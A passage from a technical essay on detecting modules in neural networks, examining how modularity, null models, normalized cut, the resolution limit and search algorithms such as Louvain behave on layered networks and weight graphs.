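which is highest when k is near √D. Take 13 layers of equal width with all weights equal, so that D = 12. If one set of connections counts as one unit of weight, blocks of 4, 4 and 5 layers have volumes of 7, 8 and 9, and

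Q = 10/12 − (7² + 8² + 9²)/24² = 0.497.

This network has no modules, but its Q is in the middle of the 0.3 to 0.7 range that the rule of thumb associates with strong communities. With 101 layers, ten blocks would give a Q of 0.81.

Depth can also break up modules that do exist. If the 13-layer network consists of two completely separate columns, the column partition scores 0.50. Cutting each column in half, into blocks of 6 and 7 layers, loses a twelfth of the edge weight but lowers the sum of squared volume shares from 0.5 to 0.252:

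Q = 11/12 − 0.252 = 0.665.

Cutting each column into three blocks gives exactly the same Q. In the four-layer example, halving separate columns lowers Q from 0.50 to 0.417, so maximizing Q leaves those columns whole. With equal widths and weights, halving raises Q in networks with six or more layers.

Normalized cut has a similar weakness, although it has no null model. Splitting the 13-layer network into blocks of 6 and 7 layers gives an n-cut of 1/11 + 1/13 = 0.168. Splitting it into two columns would give a lower n-cut only if e were below about 0.09.

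This may explain one of the results for the MLPs of Filan and colleagues. If all the weights in those networks were equally large, a split after the first of the four hidden layers would cut 256 × 256 = 65,536 connections and leave groups with volumes of 466,944 and 332,800. The n-cut would be

65,536/466,944 + 65,536/332,800 = 0.337.

The published average for pruned MLPs divided into two groups is 0.333. Trained weights are not equally large, so the match may be a coincidence. But a split between layers would also explain why, with two groups, no MLP had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled copies. Shuffling the weights within each layer leaves the total weight between layers unchanged, so a split between layers has the same n-cut in every copy.

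A division by depth can be meaningful. An image classifier may well detect simple features in its early layers and combine them in later ones, and an engineer could reasonably call these stages modules. But a depth partition would get the same Q before training if each layer had the same total weight as it does after training, so its score is not evidence that the network learned such stages.

### Directed and bipartite null models

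Signals in an MLP run one way, so a directed null model looks like the natural remedy. Leicht and Newman (2007), in *Community structure in directed networks*, give each node an out-degree, k^out, for its outgoing edges and an in-degree, k^in, for its incoming ones. If m is the total edge weight, the expected weight from node i to node j is

k_i^out k_j^in / m.

Suppose node A has many outgoing edges and few incoming ones, and node B has the reverse. An edge from B to A is then more surprising than one from A to B, so Leicht and Newman argue that the edge from B to A should add more to Q. *A Survey of Community Detection from an Operations Research Perspective* (2026) still gives their formula as the extension of Q to directed networks.

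This makes the problem worse in the running example. No edges enter the first layer or leave the last, so the group with the first two layers has 2/3 of the outgoing weight and 1/3 of the incoming weight, and the other group has the reverse. The expected share of weight inside the groups is 2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, down from 1/2, so the depth partition's Q rises to 2/3 − 4/9 = 0.222.

One of Leicht and Newman's tests helps explain the increase. They placed edges at random among 32 nodes, divided the nodes into two groups of 16, and pointed most edges between the groups from the first to the second. Undirected Q could not find the groups, because only the directions of the edges distinguished them. The directed version misplaced only one node. In an MLP, all edges between the early and late layers point the same way, so directed Q gives the depth partition a higher score for a property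 that every MLP has. This makes their algorithm a poor choice for feed-forward networks, although Leicht and Newman recommend it whenever researchers want to use both the positions and the directions of edges.

A bipartite graph has two kinds of nodes and edges only between different kinds, such as people and the events they attend. Barber (2007), in *Modularity and community detection in bipartite networks*, proposed a null model in which the expected weight between two nodes is zero if they are the same kind, and the product of their degrees divided by m if they are different kinds. Barber points out that the usual null model penalizes a group for containing two nodes of the same kind, even though such nodes can never connect. *Refinement for community structures of bipartite networks* (2021) calls these penalties meaningless and warns that they may systematically mislead the search.

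A whole MLP is bipartite, because odd-numbered layers connect only to even-numbered ones. If it is treated as a single bipartite graph, the null model still assigns a nonzero expected weight to edges between the first and fourth layers, and the depth partition again scores 0.222.

The remedy is to apply Barber's null model to each pair of adjacent layers separately. For neuron i in one layer and neuron j in the next, the expected weight is

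k_i^out k_j^in / m_l,

where m_l is the total weight between these two layers. All other pairs of neurons have an expected weight of zero. In the depth partition, each set of connections lies either entirely inside a group or entirely between groups, and the same is true in the null model. The actual and expected shares are therefore equal, and Q is 0.

The table compares the null models for e = 0.4. The columns always score 0.214 because each has half the weight of every layer.

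| Null model | Q for columns | Q for depth | Depth scores higher when e is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undirected | 0.214 | 0.167 | 0.50 |
| Directed | 0.214 | 0.222 | 0.38 |
| Bipartite, odd and even layers | 0.214 | 0.222 | 0.38 |
| Bipartite, each pair of adjacent layers | 0.214 | 0 | No value below 1 |

Under the layer-pair null model, splitting deep columns also no longer raises Q. In the 13-layer network with two separate columns, the column partition still scores 0.50, but halving both columns lowers Q to 11/12 × 0.50 = 0.458.

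The layer-pair null model also helps with the rescaling problem. In a ReLU network, we can double the second layer's incoming weights and biases and halve its outgoing weights, then halve the third layer's incoming weights and biases and double its outgoing weights. The network still computes the same function, but the middle set of connections now has a quarter of its former weight and the outer sets have twice theirs. With the usual null model, the depth partition's Q rises from 0.167 to 4/4.25 − 0.5 = 0.441. With the layer-pair null model, it stays at 0. If some layer pairs are more modular than others, rescaling still changes how much each pair counts towards the total, but the analyst can avoid this by calculating Q for each pair and taking an unweighted average.

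### Evidence from citation networks

Citation networks are also layered, because papers cite earlier papers. Researchers who study them have proposed two null models that both reduce to the layer-pair formula when no connection skips a layer. Speidel, Takaguchi and Masuda (2015), in *Community detection in directed acyclic graphs*, preserve every node's in-degree and out-degree and the order of the layers. Narimanzadeh, Hiraoka and Kivelä (2025), in *Block-corrected Modularity for Community Detection*, also preserve the total weight between every pair of layers. If L_rs is the weight from layer r to layer s, and K^out and K^in are a layer's total outgoing and incoming weights, their expected weight from node i in r to node j in s is

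k_i^out k_j^in L_rs / (K_r^out K_s^in).

Narimanzadeh and colleagues tested the null models on artificial citation networks with known communities. Each network had 200 layers of 200 nodes and two communities that ran through all the layers, like the columns of the running example. Each node averaged eight links to its own community and four to the other, and the number of links fell as a power law with the distance between layers. The researchers divided each network into two groups and compared the result with the true communities using the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which is 1 for identical partitions and about 0 for unrelated ones.

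Directed Q separated the early layers from the late ones instead of finding the communities, and its ARI was zero at every setting. The block-corrected version recovered the communities at every setting. The null model of Speidel and colleagues did so only when long links were rare, because it implies that links become exponentially rarer with distance. The difference between these two null models doesn't matter for a plain MLP, but the block-corrected one is safer for an image network with many skip connections because it copies the actual weight between every two layers.

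Speidel and colleagues maximized undirected, directed and layered versions of Q on real networks, including two citation networks from physics, a gene regulation network and the attack hierarchies of five ant colonies. The three versions usually gave similar values. For one citation network, the highest scores were 0.733, 0.733 and 0.729. In both citation networks, a search that ignored direction found the partition with the highest layered Q. They conclude that ignoring the order of the layers may do little harm in practice.

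Their conclusion probably doesn't carry over to MLPs. The citation networks had thousands of layers, one for each publication date, with about seven or eight papers per layer, and citations could skip any number of layers. An MLP has a few wide layers, and its connections don't skip any. Similar scores also did not guarantee similar groups. In one ant colony, where an exact search was possible, the best undirected and layered partitions had a Jaccard index of only 0.34, which means that both grouped together 34% of the node pairs that at least one of them did.

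The artefact also depends on how many layers can connect. If every pair of layers in a twelve-layer network were connected equally heavily, separating the first six from the last six would give a Q of −0.05. The residual stream links all of a transformer's layers in this way, so a head graph is less likely to split by depth. This fits Wang's finding that each community in GPT-2 spanned most of the layers.

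### Grouping neurons with similar connections

Another way to avoid the usual null model is to stop looking for dense groups. In *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017) argue that layered networks are disassortative, meaning that nodes connect mostly to other groups, because units in the same layer never connect. They conclude that methods for assortative networks, whose nodes connect mostly within their own group, are unsuitable.

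Their argument holds for groups that lie within one layer, but a group can also span several layers. If e is small, the columns of the running example are densely connected inside and sparsely connected to each other, so the network is disassortative with respect to its layers and assortative with respect to its columns. Ordinary methods can find such columns with a suitable null model.

Watanabe and colleagues instead group the units of each layer by what they connect to. They first turn the weights into simple edges by keeping only those whose absolute value reaches a threshold. A statistical model then describes each group c in a layer with three sets of probabilities: π_c, that a unit belongs to the group; τ_ci, that an incoming edge of the group comes from unit i in the previous layer; and τ'_cj, that an outgoing edge goes to unit j in the next layer. If unit k belongs to group c, its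 log-likelihood is

ln π_c + Σ_i A_ik ln τ_ci + Σ_j B_kj ln τ'_cj,

where A_ik and B_kj are 1 if the edge exists and 0 otherwise. The algorithm alternates between estimating which group each unit belongs to and updating the probabilities to fit. In a final step, it links groups in adjacent layers, for example if the share of possible edges that exist between them exceeds a threshold.

In the running example, a threshold between e and 1 would leave only the edges within columns. The two left neurons in each layer would then have identical connections, as would the two right ones, and the final step would join each column's groups into a chain. A threshold below e would keep every edge, so all four neurons in a layer would have identical connections. The method avoids the depth artefact, but its result depends heavily on the threshold.

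Watanabe and colleagues tested the method on data from three independent artificial networks with 15 inputs, 15 hidden units and 15 outputs each. They trained one network with 45 units per layer on the combined data, and the method correctly separated it into three parts. In a harder version, they added links between randomly chosen parts of the three original networks. The method still separated the units almost correctly with up to seven links, but not reliably with eight or more.

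They also calculated a single modularity score, Q, for each network, using a modified adjacency matrix in place of the weight graph. The entry for units i and j in this matrix is the number of units that connect to both, so two neurons in the same layer can have an edge between them. But neurons in adjacent layers of an MLP never share a neighbour, so the matrix introduces its own artefact by splitting the graph into two disconnected pieces, one with the odd-numbered layers and one with the even-numbered layers.

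In the running example with e = 1, dividing the modified graph into these two pieces gives a Q of 0.5, although the network has no modules. Treating each layer as a group gives 0.27 in the modified graph and −0.28 in the weight graph. Q from the modified matrix is therefore not comparable with values from ordinary weight graphs, and the usual rule of thumb does not apply to it. It is more reasonable to compare networks of the same shape, as Watanabe and colleagues do.

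They trained 300 networks at each of nine settings on the three-part data and compared Q with the error on new data. In several settings the correlation was between −0.55 and −0.61, so networks with higher Q tended to make smaller errors. At one setting there was no correlation. The correlation also disappeared when the inputs of the three parts depended strongly on one another, and on real data about Japanese municipalities it was only −0.028. Q therefore predicted accuracy when the task consisted of separate parts, but these results give no reason to expect modular networks to make fewer errors in general.

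### Merging groups that a search has split

In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) kept ordinary Q but corrected the groups afterwards. They used reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from rewards, to train small MLPs to move around grid worlds. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons. During training, each neuron had a position, and a penalty on long connections encouraged modules to form. In drawings of the trained networks, the modules visibly ran from input to output, but few of the groups found by Louvain, the search method for high Q, spanned the full depth.

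They give two reasons. First, the null model assumes that any two nodes could connect, but modules in an MLP span several layers, and only neurons in neighbouring layers connect. This makes the modules' internal connections relatively sparse, so Louvain subdivides them. Second, input neurons often feed many neurons in the first hidden layer, and these dense areas can form groups that span only one set of weights.

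The networks Soligo and colleagues trained have only four layers. If two separate columns of that depth have their weight spread evenly, cutting each column in half lowers Q. The cut raises Q only if the middle set of connections has less than a quarter of the weight, since at exactly a quarter Q is 1 − 1/4 − 1/4 = 1/2, the same as before the cut. Heavily penalized and pruned networks can easily have such uneven weights. The splits they observed may therefore have depended on how training distributed the weight as well as on the number of layers.

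The first part of their remedy is to leave the input neurons out of the search and then assign each one to the group to which it connects most strongly. The second part, which they call fine-tuning, merges adjacent groups step by step. It relies on two metrics. The isolation of a group is

I = W_int / (W_int + W_ext),

where W_int is the edge weight inside the group and W_ext the weight that enters or leaves it. The isolation of a partition is the average over its groups, or zero if it has only one. Correlation alignment is the ARI between the partition of the weight graph and a Louvain partition of a correlation graph, which can join neurons in any layers. At each step, the algorithm makes the merger that most increases the sum of the two metrics, and it stops when no merger increases it.

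Isolation is the leaving rate rescaled as I = (1 − ℓ)/(1 + ℓ), so unlike Q, it does not subtract an expected value. With e = 0.2, the columns of the running example have an isolation of 12/(12 + 4.8) = 0.714, while the depth partition has an isolation of 0.5 for any e. If Louvain cuts two separate 13-layer columns in half, the four halves have an average isolation of 0.845. Merging the halves of each column raises the average to 1, so the procedure repairs this kind of error.

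But a 13-layer network without modules also has an isolation of 0.845 when split into blocks of 6 and 7 layers. Merging the blocks would reduce the isolation to zero by definition, so fine-tuning would keep them apart. More generally, fine-tuning will almost never merge the last two groups. It can improve the boundaries of modules in a network known to have them, but an analyst can't use it to decide whether a network has any.

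Soligo and colleagues report that fine-tuning increased isolation by 16.8 per cent and correlation alignment by 33.7 per cent. According to their table of results, these are percentage points, not relative increases. Averaged over eight penalty strengths, isolation rose from 0.723 to 0.891 and alignment from 0.314 to 0.651, so alignment more than doubled. Treating the inputs separately as well raised isolation by another 2.4 points but lowered alignment by 1.6 points.

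These gains show that many mergers were available, but they are weak evidence that the merged groups are the true modules, because the algorithm chooses each merger to increase the sum of the same two metrics. In a stronger test, changing the weights of individual modules mostly affected movement along one axis.

The averages also obscure a harder task, in which the agent had to go to one of two keys and the modules for both axes needed information about which key was the target. At the strongest penalty, ordinary Louvain had an alignment of 0.145. Fine-tuning alone raised it to 0.287, and treating the inputs separately as well raised it to 0.652. Treating inputs separately therefore matters most when modules share them, as they probably do in most realistic tasks.

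After fine-tuning, agreement between the weight groups and the correlation groups is also no longer evidence that structure matches function, because the procedure has selected weight groups that agree with the correlations. An analyst who wants to test this agreement should measure it before merging, or correct the null model instead.

### One layer at a time or the whole network

Watanabe and colleagues cluster each layer separately, which rules out groups made of whole consecutive layers. It also lets the number of groups change from layer to layer, as it did in one of Qian and colleagues' tasks. A partition of the whole network can represent this change too, but less clearly, because a group that splits in two halfway through has to count as either one group or several.

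The drawback is that clear groups between each pair of adjacent layers may not form separate paths through the network. For example, a network might have three layers of four neurons, with all weights equal to 1. The first two neurons of the first layer connect to neurons 1 and 2 of the middle layer, and the other two connect to neurons 3 and 4. Middle neurons 1 and 3 connect to the first two neurons of the last layer, and middle neurons 2 and 4 connect to the other two.

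Taken alone, each pair of layers splits perfectly into two groups, with a Q of 0.5. But the split for the first pair divides the middle layer into {1, 2} and {3, 4}, while the split for the second divides it into {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Every neuron in the last layer receives signals from all four in the first, so no part of the network works independently from input to output. With the layer-pair null model, the best single partition of all twelve neurons has a Q of only 0.31.

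*Community detection in graphs* (2009) describes a related way to handle directed edges by duplicating each node so that one copy sends and the other receives. In an MLP, this would split the network into pairs of adjacent layers, and a neuron could belong to one group as a receiver and another as a sender, as in the middle layer of this example. However, a module would no longer have to keep the same neurons from one step to the next.

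An interpretability researcher who hopes to study a module on its own needs its members to stay together across layers. She is better off clustering the whole network with the layer-pair null model, because a group then scores well only if it meets that requirement. Calculating Q separately for each pair of layers as well would show where the groups mix. In the example, each pair has a Q of 0.5 with its own partition, but the average is at most 0.31 with a shared one because the groups mix in the middle layer.

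## How many modules to look for

Maximizing Q also determines the number of groups, while minimizing n-cut requires choosing that number, k, in advance. Using Q to set the number is less objective than it looks, because the result depends on the size of the whole graph. The same two circuits can count as two modules in a small network and as one in a large network.

### When Q merges two groups

Suppose edges with a total weight of w join groups A and B. Merging the groups changes two terms in the formula Q = 1 − Σ s_X ℓ_X − Σ s_X². The weight w no longer leaves a group, which raises Q by 2w/T, where T is twice the total edge weight. The squared volume shares s_A² + s_B² become (s_A + s_B)², which lowers Q by 2 s_A s_B. Merging therefore raises Q whenever

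w > vol(A) vol(B) / T.

The right-hand side is the weight that the null model expects between the two groups. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009) point out in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* that the internal structure of the groups doesn't matter. If the rest of the graph grows, T grows with it and the expected weight falls, until a single edge is enough to merge two groups, an effect called the resolution limit.

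The standard example comes from Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*. Thirty cliques, groups in which every node connects to every other, form a ring, with one edge between neighbouring cliques. Each clique has five nodes and ten internal edges, so its volume is 2 × 10 + 2 = 22. The graph has 30 × 10 + 30 = 330 edges, so T = 660. The null model expects a weight of 22 × 22/660 = 0.73 between two neighbours. The actual weight is 1, so merging them raises Q:

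Q (separate cliques) = 300/330 − 30 × (22/660)² = 0.876,

Q (pairs of cliques) = 315/330 − 15 × (44/660)² = 0.888.

With 20 cliques in the ring, the expected weight would be 1.1, and maximizing Q would keep the cliques separate. Grouping them in pairs gives a higher Q once there are more than 22 cliques. By the formula of Good and colleagues, groups of three give a higher Q than pairs once there are more than 66.

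Fortunato and Barthélemy conclude that a group with fewer than about √T internal edges could be a merger of smaller groups, even if the smaller groups are clear. They looked for such mergers in five real networks by maximizing Q again inside each group. The nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, with 306 neurons and 2,345 connections, first split into four groups with a Q of 0.402. Those four split into a total of 15, which had a lower Q of 0.361. A network of yeast genes split first into 9 groups and then into 57.

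All the subgroups had more internal edges than the null model for the full network predicts. They therefore meet Q's definition of a group, but this requirement is weak because a search for high Q also finds such groups in random graphs. Fortunato and Barthélemy call the second search useful but not safe, because it ignores the edges between the original groups.

### The limit in an MLP

*Quality functions in community detection* (2007) gives the resolution limit as a volume below which one edge is enough to merge two groups. For two groups of equal volume joined by an edge of weight 1, the limit is √T, where T is twice the total edge weight. The MLPs of Filan and colleagues, with 784 inputs, four hidden layers of 256 neurons and ten outputs, have 399,872 weights. If every weight were 1, T would be 799,744 and the limit about 894. If pruning then removed 90 per cent of the weights in each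 layer, T would be 79,974 and the limit about 283.

The first figure has little practical meaning. In the unpruned network, a single neuron in the first hidden layer has a volume of 784 + 256 = 1,040, so no circuit that includes one could fall below the limit. Small circuits can fall below it after pruning. A circuit with six neurons in each hidden layer, fully connected from layer to layer, has 3 × 36 = 108 edges and a volume of 216. If one link joins two such circuits, each volume rises to 217 and the expected weight between them is 217²/79,974 = 0.59. The actual weight is 1, so merging them raises Q. With ten neurons per layer, each circuit has 300 internal edges, and merging two circuits raises Q if five links join them.

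The layer-pair null model from the previous section raises the limit for merging but does not remove it. Each pair of adjacent hidden layers has about 6,554 edges after pruning, and each small circuit has 36 of them. The expected weight between the circuits is 2 × 36 × 36/6,554 = 0.40 per layer pair, or about 1.2 in total, so one link no longer merges the circuits, but two still do.

Some weighted graphs have no resolution limit. Good and colleagues give each clique the same external weight as in the ring but spread it evenly over all the other cliques. With 30 cliques, the weight between any two is 2/29 ≈ 0.07, far below the expected 0.73, and maximizing Q never merges them, however many there are. An unpruned MLP is probably closer to this case, because thousands of small weights join any two sizeable groups. Pruning leaves a few strong links between some groups and none between others,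 as in the ring. An analyst comparing the number of groups before and after pruning can therefore expect maximizing Q to merge groups for different reasons in the two graphs.

### The resolution parameter

Reichardt and Bornholdt, in *Statistical Mechanics of Community Detection*, introduced a parameter γ that multiplies the expected weight. The score becomes

Q_γ = 1 − Σ s_X ℓ_X − γ Σ s_X²,

which is Newman's Q when γ = 1. Two groups now merge when w > γ vol(A) vol(B)/T, so a higher γ gives smaller groups. In the ring of 30 cliques, any γ above 30/22 = 1.36 keeps the cliques apart, and none of them breaks up until γ exceeds 25.

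This works because all the cliques are the same size. *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (Lancichinetti and Fortunato, 2011) shows that a high γ also splits large groups, including random ones with no internal groups. In one example, a graph has two cliques of 13 nodes and a random group whose nodes have an average degree of 100. Once the random group has more than about 230 nodes, every γ either merges the cliques or splits the random group. Whether this happens depends on the sizes and densities of the groups, not on the size of the whole graph.

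The same can happen in the pruned MLP. Suppose it has two circuits with six neurons per hidden layer, joined by one link and each with one more link to the rest. Each has a volume of 218, so keeping them apart requires γ > 79,974/218² = 1.68. Suppose it also has a large block of 20,000 edges with an average degree of 50 and no internal groups. By the estimate Lancichinetti and Fortunato use, the best way to halve a random graph of this density cuts about 39 per cent of the edges, or 7,836. Each half has a volume of 20,000, so the block stays whole only if

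γ < 7,836 × 79,974/20,000² = 1.57.

No γ meets both conditions. A block with four layers and equally many edges between each pair of adjacent layers would split at an even lower γ, 1.33, because a cut between the middle layers removes only a third of its edges.

Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues, in *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach*, knew of no principle for choosing γ in advance. An analyst can instead run a multiresolution scan, which searches for the best partition at many values of γ and looks for one that persists. In the running example with e = 0.2, the columns are the best partition from γ = 0.33 to γ = 1.11. Below this range everything is in one group, and above it each column splits between its second and third layers. The scan shows how much a result depends on γ, but each partition still uses one γ for the whole graph. Xiang and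 Hu (2011), in *Limitation of multi-resolution methods in community detection*, found that large communities can split before small ones become visible, even when all of them are cliques. A partition that persists over a wide range of γ is therefore good evidence only if the modules are of similar size.

### The constant Potts model

Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011), in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*, replace the null model with a constant. Their constant Potts model adds up the weight inside each group and subtracts γ for every pair of nodes in it. Two groups with n_A and n_B nodes merge when

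w / (n_A n_B) > γ.

The left-hand side is the density of connections between the groups, and T does not appear. Neighbouring five-node cliques merge when γ is below 1/25 = 0.04, however many cliques the ring has.

Traag and colleagues also define exactly what it means to have no resolution limit. If we take the best partition of a graph, keep some of its groups and delete the rest, the remaining groups must still be the best partition of what is left. The constant Potts model meets this condition, but Q does not for any γ. Meeting it doesn't guarantee the right groups, because the analyst still has to choose γ, and with γ = 0.03 the model merges the cliques in every ring.

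In its ordinary form the model is also a poor choice for deep networks, because it subtracts γ even for pairs of neurons that could never connect. In the 13-layer version of the running example, with two neurons per column in each layer and e = 0.2, the weight between the columns is 12 × 8 × 0.2 = 19.2, spread over 26 × 26 = 676 pairs of neurons, a density of 0.028. If one column is cut into blocks of 6 and 7 layers, the weight between the blocks is 4, spread over 12 × 14 = 168 pairs, a density of 0.024. A γ high enough to separate the columns therefore also splits each column in two.

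Subtracting γ only for pairs in adjacent layers solves this. The density is then 0.2 between the columns and 1 between the blocks, so any γ from 0.2 to 1 finds the columns at any depth. Each group's term still depends only on the group itself, so the modified model has no resolution limit either. However, γ is now a threshold on average weight size, which often differs between layers, so the analyst would have to normalize the weights first or choose a γ for each pair of layers.

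| Score | Merging A and B improves the score when | Analyst chooses | Depends on the rest of the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newman's Q | w > vol(A) vol(B)/T | Nothing | Yes |
| Q with a resolution parameter | w > γ vol(A) vol(B)/T | γ | Yes |
| Constant Potts model | w > γ n_A n_B | γ | No |
| n-cut | Always, unless both leaving rates are zero | k | Through k |

### Choosing k for the normalized cut

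The leaving rate of a merged group is never higher than the larger of the two original rates, so merging never increases n-cut. In the ring of 30 cliques, n-cut is 30 × 2/22 = 2.73 for separate cliques, 15 × 2/44 = 0.68 for pairs and 0 for the whole ring. Without a fixed k, a search for the lowest n-cut would always put everything in one group. With k = 12, it would divide the ring into blocks of two or three cliques, and the output would not show that there were 30 cliques.

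Converting n-cuts into Q before comparing them across values of k brings back the resolution limit. For groups of equal volume the conversion is exact, so the result is highest when the cliques are grouped in pairs. The rise in n-cut with each additional group is more informative. In the ring, n-cut rises by only 0.14 from 29 groups to 30, because the extra group just separates two cliques, but by about 1.2 from 30 to 31, because a clique has to be broken up. A jump like this plays the same role as an eigengap.

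Filan and colleagues used k = 12 in their main experiments and repeated some of them with other values. They trained 40 pruned MLPs, ten with dropout and ten without on each of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures. They compared each network with 320 shuffled copies. The table shows average n-cuts for MNIST and, in the last column, results for all 40 networks.

| k | No dropout: trained | No dropout: shuffled | Dropout: trained | Dropout: shuffled | Networks with a lower n-cut than all 320 copies |
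|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.330 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0 of 40 |
| 4 | 2.000 | 2.042 | 1.840 | 2.039 | 37 of 40 |
| 7 | 4.556 | 4.710 | 4.222 | 4.712 | 40 of 40 |
| 10 | 7.137 | 7.397 | 6.688 | 7.421 | 39 of 40 |

The conclusion barely depends on k from k = 4 upwards. With dropout, the trained networks' average n-cut is about 10 per cent below that of their shuffled copies at each of k = 4, 7, 10 and 12. Filan and colleagues conjecture that the finding holds for any k that is neither very small nor close to the number of neurons.

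At k = 2, the average n-cuts of the trained networks were no lower than those of the copies, and mostly slightly higher. The cut between layers described in the previous section would explain this. If so, the result is weak evidence about whether these networks have two modules, because the search never compared columns. Repeating the test with a score that does not reward splitting a network by depth would settle the question.

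The test supports the claim that training arranges the weights in a more clustered way than chance would, but it does not show how many modules there are. Without dropout, each additional group raised n-cut by an average of 0.83 between k = 2 and 4, 0.85 between 4 and 7, 0.86 between 7 and 10, and 0.87 between 10 and 12. With dropout, the average increases over the same ranges were 0.75, 0.79, 0.82 and 0.83. These increases show no sign of a jump, so twelve is a setting of the algorithm, not an estimate of the number of modules in these networks.

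### Near-tied partitions

Even with a suitable γ or k, many different partitions can have almost the same score. The ring of 30 cliques has two ways of pairing neighbours, and both have the same Q, 0.888. One pairs the first clique with the second, and the other pairs the second with the third, so no two cliques are paired in both.

Good and colleagues show that such ties are typical of modular graphs. If a graph has k groups of equal volume, merging two of them lowers Q by at most 2/k², which is 0.005 for 20 groups. The number of ways to combine sparsely connected groups ranges from 2^(k−1), if the groups form a chain, to the number of ways to partition k objects, if every group connects to every other. For 12 groups, these bounds are 2,048 and 4,213,597. Good and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in most weighted networks, partly because many are dense. Most weight graphs of neural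 networks are both weighted and dense.

The ties matter because the partitions can disagree mainly about the largest groups, which an analyst would probably study first. Good and colleagues found this in the metabolic network of a bacterium, with 482 nodes and 1,223 edges. They sampled many partitions with high Q and measured the average distance between them, then merged all but the largest groups in each partition into one and measured again. When they kept the nine largest groups, the average distance fell by just 0.05 per cent. It fell below half its original value only when they kept no more than the two largest.

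Reichardt and Bornholdt argue that a network is less truly modular if it has many near-ties, meaning dissimilar partitions that score almost as well as the best. By that rule, the ring of cliques would be hardly modular, even though its groups are very clear. This conflict can be resolved by looking at how the partitions differ. In a ring of 24 cliques, Good and colleagues found that partitions with high Q combined intact cliques in different ways, while those with low Q cut through many cliques. Near-ties that combine the same small groups differently are evidence for those groups. If the partitions have no such groups in common, Reichardt and Bornholdt's rule is more convincing.

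Near-ties are a smaller problem for studies that only compare scores. Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, trained eleven variants of a recurrent network, 20 times each, on three decision tasks. Some used measurements from mouse cortex to set the initial weights, position the neurons or penalize connections. Three variants reached a Q of about 0.4 to 0.5, while the weakly modular ones stayed near 0.1. A search that fell a few hundredths short of the best Q would still rank those three above the weakly modular ones.

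Shakiba and colleagues also interpret the high values as a sign of distinct functional subnetworks, and near-ties matter more for this claim. Q alone cannot show how many subnetworks there are, or whether another search of the same trained network would find the same ones. A high Q also doesn't seem to require functional measurements. The three most modular variants all combined real neuron positions with the same kind of connection penalty, but one of them started from ordinary weights.

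### Search algorithms

The simplest search for high Q is greedy merging. It starts with every node in its own group, repeatedly makes the merger that raises Q most, and stops when no merger would raise Q. It never undoes a merger, so an early mistake stays in the result.

Louvain is also greedy, but it moves single nodes. It visits the nodes in turn and moves each to the neighbouring group that raises Q most. When no move raises Q, it treats each group as a single node and starts again. The order of the visits is usually random, so different runs can give different partitions. *Community detection in networks* (2016), a guide to these methods, suggests a partial remedy for the resolution limit that Louvain's developers recommended, which is to use the first level, before any groups are combined. This recovers the cliques in the ring.

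Louvain sometimes returns a group in which some members have no path to the others inside the group. The Leiden algorithm prevents this by adding a step that can divide a group again before treating it as a single node. But when Leiden maximizes the same Q, the resolution limit and the near-ties remain.

Simulated annealing is slower. It tries random changes and sometimes accepts one that lowers Q, which helps it escape from partitions that no single change can improve. It accepts such changes less often as the search goes on.

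Filan and colleagues use spectral clustering to find k groups with a low n-cut. They compute the k eigenvectors of the normalized Laplacian with the lowest eigenvalues. Each neuron has one entry in each eigenvector, and these entries give its position in a k-dimensional space. The k-means algorithm then places k centres at random, assigns each neuron to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its neurons, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The result depends on where the centres start, so the software keeps the best of several attempts. Ten attempts were enough for the small networks, but they used 100 for the ImageNet networks, whose clustering was less stable. Because k-means minimizes distances in this space rather than n-cut itself, even the best possible k-means result may not have the lowest n-cut.

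Good and colleagues advise particular caution with algorithms that always return the same partition, including greedy merging and some spectral methods, because a single partition doesn't show the alternatives. Repeated runs of Louvain can also understate how varied the alternatives are. In the metabolic network, the average number of edges per node inside a group had a standard deviation across partitions of 0.095 for Louvain and 0.223 for simulated annealing. Twenty Louvain partitions may therefore be similar only because Louvain tends to find a certain kind of partition.

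Wang (2026) used Louvain to divide GPT-2's attention heads into five communities, with a Q of 0.283. If the communities had equal volumes, merging an average pair would lower Q by only about 0.03, so a division into four would score nearly as well. The resolution limit could also have hidden smaller groups. If all 1,051 edges counted equally, T would be 2,102 and √T about 46. An average head has 14.6 edges, so three have about 44 in total, and a single edge between two such groups would be enough to merge them.

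The community of 30 heads that Wang tested may contain several circuits. Removing all 30 heads harmed copying more than removing only the five induction heads. This result is consistent with either a core circuit with supporting heads or a merger of circuits that are only partly involved in copying. Searching for smaller communities within the 30 heads and removing each one separately could distinguish the two explanations.

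### Reporting agreement between partitions

An analyst can describe run-to-run variation by comparing every pair of partitions. One option is the adjusted Rand index (ARI) from the previous section. Good and colleagues use the variation of information (VI), which is 0 for identical partitions:

VI = H(C | C′) + H(C′ | C).

The first term is the average number of bits needed to specify a node's group in partition C when its group in C′ is known, and the second term swaps C and C′. The ring of 30 cliques shows why it helps to report the two terms separately.

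| Partitions compared | ARI | H(C given C′) | H(C′ given C) | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cliques (C) and pairs (C′) | 0.60 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One pairing (C) and the other (C′) | 0.41 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the first comparison, one partition only subdivides the other's groups, so the two are compatible and one of the two terms is zero. In the second, each partition separates cliques that the other joins. The ARI is well below 1 in both cases and does not show this difference.

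The co-assignment matrix is a more detailed record. It gives the share of runs in which each pair of neurons was in the same group. If half of the runs merged neighbouring cliques into pairs one way and half merged them the other way, two nodes in the same clique would have a value of 1, and two nodes in neighbouring cliques would have a value of 0.5. Keeping only the pairs of nodes with a value of 1 would recover all 30 cliques, even though no single run had found them.

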